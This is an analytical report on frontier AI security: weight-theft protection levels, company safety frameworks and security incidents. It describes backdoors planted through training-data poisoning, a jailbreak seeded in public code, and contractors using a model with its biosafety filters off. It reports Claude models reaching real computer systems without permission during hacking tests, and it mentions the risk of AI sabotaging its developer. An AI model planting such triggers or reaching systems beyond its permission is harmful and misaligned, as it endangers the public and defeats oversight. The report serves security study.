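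OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration doesn't confirm this, because it runs on an ordinary computer with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The software passes all 91 public tests, but these check its logic rather than any chip. Researchers have also shown that physical attacks on such chips are possible, and someone who extracts the secret key from an approved chip can produce signatures that look valid.

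The SL5 draft requires more of the chips, which must block the computer they are plugged into from reading their memory, encrypt everything they send to one another, and resist tampering. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relied on the computer's main processor for some of these protections, and that chipmakers didn't design their products to withstand physical attack. A compromised computer might also combine approved operations to leak information that none of them would leak alone. Researchers have proposed defenses against this, but it is unclear whether those defenses would work for everything a developer does with its weights.

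RAND's most ambitious proposal is a sealed device that stores the weights, answers questions and allows limited further training, but cannot release the weights. Organisations that verify websites' identities already protect their most important encryption keys in a similar way. But a key is tiny, and a large model might need many such devices working together at high speed. In 2024 RAND knew of no working version. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 experts ranked the field's needs. The device was still listed as something to develop and ranked eighth in importance, while confidential computing ranked fourth.

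### A model that nobody can alter unseen

The group that wants Alder's help with a virus might get it without stealing Alder. If an accomplice could alter Alder's training so that a secret phrase switched off its refusals, the group could open an account and type the phrase. Protection against such secret changes is called integrity, and it needs different defences from secrecy.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to spot in performance tests. Subversion includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, and secret loyalties, in which a model would pursue the attacker's aims without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne don't think current models are capable of secret loyalties, but backdoors already work. In 2025 a security researcher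 known as Pliny the Liberator gave users a way past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model by placing text in public code that DeepSeek used to train it. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop harmful material from coming in. A digital fingerprint of the finished weights would reveal later tampering, but not a backdoor learned during training. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend four kinds of defence: securing the developer's systems, screening training data and recording where it came from, examining the finished model for suspicious behaviour, and monitoring the model in use in case something got through. They consider all four underdeveloped, and found no equivalent of RAND's levels to show how much protection would stop which attacker. The SL5 draft makes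 integrity an explicit aim, but acknowledges a weakness in its screening of incoming data.

Integrity also affects whether SL5 is worthwhile when freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. In *Security*, a talk to policymakers and researchers, Thiergart (2025) argued that sabotage would still matter if China caught up with the United States. If both countries were using AI to speed up AI research, even a short setback might put one of them permanently behind. This is speculative, but it explains why a state with an equally good model might still attack.

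### Who could build it, and when

Nobody in this debate thinks that a company could reach SL5 today. They disagree about how much a company could do by itself.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, thinks the US government should own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. The industry may be able to afford them, since Anthropic already spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing and infrastructure. But companies have little commercial reason to spend so much on security. Most of the harm from a stolen or corrupted model would fall on other people, and a company that paid for SL5 alone could fall behind rivals that didn't.

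Reaching SL5 requires some help that developers can't buy. Intelligence agencies know which companies foreign spies are targeting, and can check job applicants against secret records. Nevo also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using techniques that commercial testers can't copy. Gekker and colleagues also conclude that no single company can handle threats from states. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from several of their recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting know-how at the highest levels might also require government help, and expected this to disrupt daily work even more than protecting weights.

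The loss of research speed is harder to estimate. Thiergart warned in the 2025 talk that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers would move to a remote desert site. Thiergart also thought that strictly dividing secrets between teams would slow research too much for companies to remain competitive.

The Task Force's draft aims to reduce these burdens by replacing government clearances with private vetting and allowing secure offices in places like San Francisco to connect to distant data centres over encrypted lines. But Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting is good enough or that long-distance lines can be made safe from the strongest states. If the lines can't be made safe, the company must choose between weaker security and slower research. Thiergart also left open whether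 a company could serve customers at all at SL5.

Despite these doubts, Thiergart and colleagues argue that work has to begin years before anyone needs SL5. Chipmakers must include the security features before they finalise a chip's design, and a company can't easily turn an ordinary data centre into a Red Zone. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without a change of course, AI will be automating AI research before any company reaches SL5.

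Nevo also argues for preparing early, and adds that developing the tools doesn't slow anyone down until somebody decides to use them. This is convincing for research and small trials, but less so for data centres costing tens of billions, since that money would be spent even if nobody ever needed them. Nevo's plan does start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites. The pilot sites could run models but not train them from scratch, and a developer could move a model like Alder there if it discovered only after training how dangerous the model was.

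## How company policies tie security to a model's abilities

Strong security is expensive and slows research, so a developer is unlikely to apply it to every model. In their frontier safety frameworks, the leading American companies decide in advance which abilities call for which protection. Anthropic (2026) calls these "conditional, or if-then, commitments", under which a company must guard a model better if the model can do something dangerous. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

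### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides what security a model needs. Suppose OpenAI had trained the imaginary model Alder. Staff would test Alder and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders who compare them with the framework's thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Alder would give that help, so OpenAI would have to protect it to the High standard of security and add safeguards against misuse before offering it to the public.

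Staff would then write a second report on whether the safeguards work. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A model reaches the higher, Critical threshold in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use laboratory equipment to make a biological weapon without human help. Protection must then start during development, because someone could steal or misuse the model before its release. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what this protection should be. If a model reaches the threshold before it does, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the protection is specified.

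In 2026 OpenAI had to apply this part of the framework to a real model. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and two weeks later its *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. OpenAI wrote stricter rules for isolating and monitoring the model, allowed training and tests that met them, and kept much of the remaining work on hold. This arguably complies with the framework, because OpenAI itself decides what the Critical standard requires. But it also means that a halt need last only until the company has written a standard and met it.

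OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Under the framework's 2025 text, most models undergo their main check just before release.

### ASL-3 and the insiders it left out

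Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, hoping to define them once it understood the risks better. ASL numbers don't correspond to RAND's security levels (SLs), so a company can meet ASL-3 without being at SL3.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 security. Staff who needed the weights would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. Their computers would run only approved software. Fake model weights would serve as bait for intruders, and outside testers would simulate attacks, including some by insiders. Some of this resembles RAND's SL3, but RAND would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly.

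Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had recruited or compromised. An engineer skilled enough to steal Alder's weights, with or without a foreign government's help, would therefore be outside the standard, although SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

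The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the danger from a model like Alder arises when large numbers of people can use it without safeguards, and a technique for bypassing the filters is more likely to cause this than a theft. Second, relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. The second reason is reasonable, though it depends on how many employees could do it. The first is less convincing, because a thief who posted the weights online would immediately and permanently give everyone access to a copy without safeguards.

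### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards, which many people took to mean that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

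Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied pause. It also split the policy into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it won't commit to following alone. Protection against theft by states, previously part of the loosely defined ASL-4, is now one of these recommendations, at roughly RAND's SL4. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

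The table shows the terms on security in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
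| Automate AI research | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

Alder belongs in the first row, so even the recommendations would not require SL4 for it. Another threshold covers AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work, and its safeguards mostly involve controlling the model.

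Anthropic has found the threshold for automating AI research hard to define. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding test because progress compounds. If computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, their combined effect would grow ninefold, and at double the speed it would grow 81-fold.

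Anthropic promised more openness to make up for the looser commitments. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals by which it invites the public to judge it. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. The report also explains why Anthropic is continuing despite that danger. If the explanation relies heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

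### Whom the weights need protecting from

SL4 looks low for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that stealing it would not make even users backed by top-tier states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Those states would probably make stealing the model a top priority, and stopping their top-priority operations takes SL5.

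Anthropic's answer may be the condition attached to the recommendation, under which security must be good enough against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Those bound by the regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. SL4 could therefore be enough if the most capable states were inside the regime, but probably not if one of them was outside it and determined to get the model.

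Suppose the United States and China agreed on safety rules and could check each other's companies. A Chinese company that stole Alder would have to guard and restrict it as carefully as the American developer had. The theft would still be a commercial loss, but it would do little to help the group planning an epidemic. Alder's developer could concentrate on defending against criminals and states outside the agreement. This would make security cheaper, which would give companies and governments another reason to join.

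This works only if the rules also reach stolen copies. A state that had secretly stolen a model would be unlikely to offer it for inspection, and might want it for the military uses the rules were supposed to prevent. Companies would also need to be confident in the inspections before relaxing their security, since they couldn't get stolen weights back if they were wrong.

### When Anthropic would still wait

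Appendix A of the policy contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
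- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says this is the situation it fears, and it may well be the most likely one, but the company promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in that case. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, because companies don't usually reveal what their unreleased models can do. Neither promise to delay would apply to Alder, which can help make a virus but can't replace a research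 team.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with demanding safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors were careless. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic defends the change by describing a collective-action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful but loses by being careful alone. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

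1. The risk to the public depends on what all developers do.
2. The safeguards needed for the most capable models may be so demanding that one company would have to stop or slow down to build them.
3. Its competitors would carry on, and governments wouldn't prevent them.
4. The least careful companies would then set the pace, while the careful one lost its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
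5. A company that stopped alone could therefore leave the world less safe, so it shouldn't bind itself to do so.

The point about shared risk is most convincing when several companies have similar models. If a competitor guarded a model like Alder badly, a thief would steal that one instead, and better security at Alder's developer would achieve little. But if Alder were well ahead of every other model, whether anyone could steal a model with its abilities would depend largely on its developer's security. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it promises to wait when it has a clear lead.

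The evidence about how burdensome this security would be is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5, but the level Anthropic turned into a recommendation is SL4. Although SL4 is certainly hard to reach, RAND did not call it impossible, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how long it would have to pause to get there.

Anthropic's prediction that competitors would carry on was plausible in February 2026, when the company described American politics as favouring competitiveness over regulation. Six months later OpenAI slowed its training for safety reasons, so leading companies will sometimes accept a delay voluntarily. But that delay included a pause of only two weeks in part of the training. Reaching SL4 security would probably take much longer, and a competitor might not be willing to wait that long.

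The claim that the world would be worse off if Anthropic fell behind is the hardest to test, because Anthropic is judging its own importance and has a commercial interest in continuing. A pause might even leave the world better off. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable and then justified releasing the model anyway.

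Anthropic replies that the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is rarely strong enough to persuade anyone else. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue convincingly that they are safe, but passing doesn't show that they are very dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. If a company paused on evidence like this, outsiders could easily conclude that it was exaggerating, and its customers would switch to other companies.

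Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, also defends the new version by arguing that the old one created bad incentives. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The old rules could therefore leave the public less informed about the risk.

Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold left much room for judgement. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published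 a report on sabotage risks anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold, leaving only a much higher one for AI research.

Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to separate risk assessment from the decision about what to do, but a weaker reason to drop the consequences altogether, because someone outside the company could have made the assessment. Anthropic plans to use outside reviewers, but it is required to only when important information is redacted from a highly capable model's Risk Report, or when the Trust asks. It gave the Trust this power in April 2026, after Williams and Freund had complained that the company would mostly be "grading its own homework".

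Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic let people believe the pause was more binding than it was, which makes its new promises harder to trust. They worry that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. And they argue that if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it does.

They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum budget or staff for safety work, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. This objection seems particularly strong because the collective-action argument applies only to promises that would make a company fall behind. A board vote takes little time, and even a fixed safety budget would cost far less than a pause.

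Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and saw three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

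### What other developers promise

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how much OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but they still tie its standard to a competitor's. If every company only had to be somewhat more protective than the worst one, the others could relax their safeguards whenever the worst one did.

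*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. The table below includes five of those companies, along with four Chinese companies that had published no such policy. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies are based on the paper's findings. Those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own texts.

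| Developer | Security promised | If security falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | ASL-3 or better; SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry | Delay only in the situations in Appendix A |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | For High models, layered defences, restricted access, constant monitoring and outside audits, with no RAND level named | For Critical models, halt development until it has specified a standard |
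| Google DeepMind (2025) | A RAND level recommended for each dangerous ability, with reasons | No clear commitment to halt |
| Meta (2025) | For the most dangerous models, access for only a few experts; little detail on other measures | Stop development, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI (2025) | "Appropriate" information security, with no details | "May" temporarily shut the system down |
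| Z.ai and MiniMax (2025) | Promised to publish a framework but had not | No published policy |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba (2025) | Neither promised nor published a framework | No published policy |

A company without a published framework may still secure its models, but outsiders can't tell which abilities would lead it to strengthen a model's security or keep the weights private. The decision to keep weights private matters more for companies that usually publish them.

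Meta's condition could also excuse it from acting if a competitor's model already enabled the same catastrophe, because Meta's model would then not "uniquely" enable it, however badly Meta protected the weights.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, then all at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four areas, which counted equally towards the overall score. For each criterion, a company got 0% if it didn't mention the practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". One researcher initially scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked the results for consistency.

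| Framework | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks, including security | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
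| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could borrow well-established practices from other industries. Even this imaginary company would score poorly on risk analysis, partly because nobody had stated what probability of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

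Some companies described the level of security a model would require but said little about the measures that would provide it, while others did the reverse. Meta scored 75% for the level and 10% for the measures, and OpenAI scored 10% and 40%. Amazon scored highest on measures, at 74%, for nearly three pages of detail that included its encryption standards. An outsider needs to know both the level and the measures to judge whether the measures are good enough, and no company scored above 50% for showing that its measures would reach the level it had set.

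The scores reflect what companies wrote, so a company with excellent security could score badly if it published little about it. They also involve judgement. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch also counts what companies do. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, and SaferAI helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score.

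Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the rewrite. That version scored 50% on readiness to halt development when safeguards fall short, tied with OpenAI, Meta and xAI for the highest score. Anthropic would probably score lower on this now, though the Risk Reports might raise its score for openness.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published the following month, left those thresholds out.

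## How secure the leading developers are, and how outsiders can tell

A company can promise security it hasn't yet built, and outsiders rarely see the systems that guard a model's weights. They have to rely on leaks to journalists, the companies' own reports, and incidents that become public. As of late 2026, this evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out most criminals, but not a capable and determined state.

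### At or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3.

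Anthropic disputes this account of the reviews and says that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. A reviewer without that access might miss a strong defence and rate the company too low, or miss a weakness and rate it too high. The objection is therefore a good reason to be less sure of the rating, but not to think Anthropic's security is better than the rating suggests.

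*Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It may draw on some of the same people and documents, so the agreement is only weak confirmation. The reviews in the newspaper's story cover only two companies, so security at Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers could be better or worse.

Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to share secret threat assessments and provide specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, puts more of the blame on the companies. She thinks their spending on cybersecurity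 doesn't match their warnings about AI, and that the government should require them to do more.

Secrets other than the weights are also worth stealing. In the same week, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A spy might need only a few documents to steal those discoveries, and limits on outgoing data would barely slow the transfer of such small files.

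### What Anthropic admits it cannot stop

Anthropic's own documents largely support the reported rating. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company says that its ASL-3 security protects weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. It does not claim protection against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with resources like a state's, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic writes that stopping such insiders and the strongest state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

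This is close to what SL3 requires against outside attackers, since RAND would require protection against a group with a state's resources only at SL4. The clearest gap is in protection against insiders, so a reader with only the February report could have guessed that Anthropic was somewhat below SL3, even if every measure in it worked perfectly.

Anthropic also lists ten notable security measures. The table compares some of them with RAND's proposals for SL3.

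| Area | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Even authorised staff can't read them directly | A second employee must approve access |
| Copies | Several people, including a senior executive, approve any full copy | Technical controls block storage outside the company's own secure area |
| Outgoing data | Closed environments release output very slowly | Limits on transfer speed, with no figure given |
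| Layers of defence | Two independent layers, each able to hold alone | Layers that prevent, detect and respond to attacks |
| Insiders | Included | Only unsophisticated ones included |

Anthropic may do more than this, since it withheld some details of the two-person rule, and an entire appendix elsewhere in the report, for public safety reasons. Several of the other measures make stolen passwords less useful to an outside hacker. Staff log in with a physical key on a company device, some must log in again every hour, and the most sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations. Most of these measures would not stop an engineer who already had the right key and was working at an approved computer.

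Anthropic took a similar position in its next Risk Report, in August. According to Faisal, the company said its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and that no other frontier developer's was either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had far stronger models by the time it wrote the report.

A company has little to gain from exaggerating its own weaknesses, so Anthropic's admission is fairly strong evidence about its own security. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and because the idea that everyone falls short supports its argument against stopping while others continue.

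### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill. The term covers insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Critics and Anthropic staff have argued about how many people this includes, partly because Claude is available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights run in other companies' data centres.

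One critic read the definition literally and argued that it seemed to include any data-centre executive at Amazon or Google with access to machines that process Claude's weights. On that reading, Anthropic's standard would offer no assurance against perhaps hundreds of people outside the company, some of them working for competitors. The critic later allowed that the number might be only in the tens.

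An Anthropic employee replied that the term referred to people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom work at Anthropic. The standard did cover a partner's staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. The employee had asked around but still didn't know why the definition was worded that way.

This reading makes the promise stronger but harder to keep. Suppose the imaginary model Alder runs in a rented data centre, and a criminal syndicate bribes a technician there. On the employee's reading, though not the critic's, Alder's developer promised to stop the technician, and it has to do so in a building it doesn't run.

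The critic doubted that Anthropic could do this, arguing that even a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack of machines could read the weights while they were in use. Another participant answered that being near a machine is not the same as having access to its data. Amazon's Nitro system gives no Amazon employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group examined the system and found no gaps that undermined this claim. The critic replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it.

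These arguments are mostly about different attacks. Nitro's design is good evidence that a cloud company's employee can't just log in and copy the weights. It is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe from someone who opens the machine, and AI chips are not designed to withstand that kind of attack. But that person would need time alone with a working machine in a guarded building, a difficulty the critic ignores by assuming "unlimited" access.

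Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing roughly how many people it excludes and which companies employ them. That information would help a thief very little. Its February report adds to the confusion. It defines sophisticated insiders by their access in one passage, but in another it lists them alongside "insiders who have persistent access" as if the two groups were different.

### The record of incidents

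Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The main incidents reported at OpenAI and Anthropic since then have involved the use of models or break-ins to other systems, not stolen weights. The record of incidents still shows how attackers get in and how long a company takes to notice.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took useful private information about its technology without needing access to the model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites this as an early example of poor security at a frontier company.

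A year later, the consultancy Gladstone AI, which advises US agencies, talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. The Washington Times (2024), summarising the findings, called security at some leading laboratories "pitiful". Insiders often know about shortcuts that never appear in official documents, but those who agree to talk may be the most worried. It is hard to tell how much security has improved since then, because Gladstone AI's findings and RAND's ratings come from different methods.

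The best-documented case of unauthorised use concerns Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. A few contractors at firms that label training data exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used it for purposes outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

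Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The response was fast, but the contractors had already had access for weeks. Anthropic could cut them off because they never got the weights.

Anthropic was also slow to notice a problem in its own testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. The models were taking hacking tests with their safeguards deliberately switched off, and an outside firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the models had this unintended connection 141,006 times. Anthropic discovered the problem only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it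 to review its old tests.

In both cases, Anthropic started looking because of something that happened outside the company, and a company can't confirm a theft it never noticed. But a company that missed the contractors might still catch someone copying out the weights, because the weights are a very large file, whereas misuse of an API key looks much like ordinary use.

### Former spies and a six-week delay

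OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired people who used to work in intelligence or law enforcement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation that relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff for signs of risk, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council.

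Some developers have also restricted access within their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its buildings. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its main AI laboratory.

The companies have reason to worry about their own staff. Anthropic's stock-market filing says that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and that it expects more to do so. Some of these applicants may have wanted only the salary. The filing also warns that states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. RAND's security levels include defences against planted job applicants only from SL4 up.

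Former intelligence officers know how foreign spy agencies recruit people and can probably spot a suspicious applicant sooner than an ordinary recruiter. But they can't replace technical barriers, because if an engineer can copy the weights, the company has to hope its investigators notice the engineer in time.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research is continuing.

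The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on better methods during the delay and its competitors can keep training.

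The estimate doesn't measure how much the delay improves security, which depends on what Anthropic does with the time. In six weeks a company could remove unnecessary access to the weights, require more approvals and look for stray copies, but it could not design and install the purpose-built hardware that SL4 requires. Nobody can steal the new model's weights until they exist, so the delay also postpones that risk, but Anthropic's current models stay exposed in the meantime.

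### Ways of checking

Outsiders can learn about a company's security from the company itself, from reviewers, from people who attack its systems, or from evaluators who work inside it.

**Self-reports** draw on the best information, but the company decides what to look for and what to publish. The Mythos Preview case shows that even a company trying to be honest can leave things out. Anthropic's February report omitted the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers because Anthropic hadn't thought of them as a source of risk, and readers couldn't have discovered the omission from the report. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

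Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic discloses alarming things it could have kept quiet. His view depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. The reports also go out of date quickly. The August one covers events only up to 15 July, and companies now release new models every few weeks.

**External review** means that someone outside the company checks its report, ideally with access to the underlying evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one but didn't for the August report, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes. That report does include a review by Claude, which raised at least one of the same concerns as Mowshowitz. Claude can find gaps in an argument, but it was trained by the company under review and probably could not inspect a data centre.

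**Attack tests** are the most direct way to check whether a thief could get in. A company can hire a team to break into its systems, or run a bug-hunting programme that rewards anyone who reports a flaw. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, September 2026) described a case in which participants in such a programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT. The case shows that ChatGPT had a weakness, but not how close anyone could get to the model weights, which should sit behind further defences.

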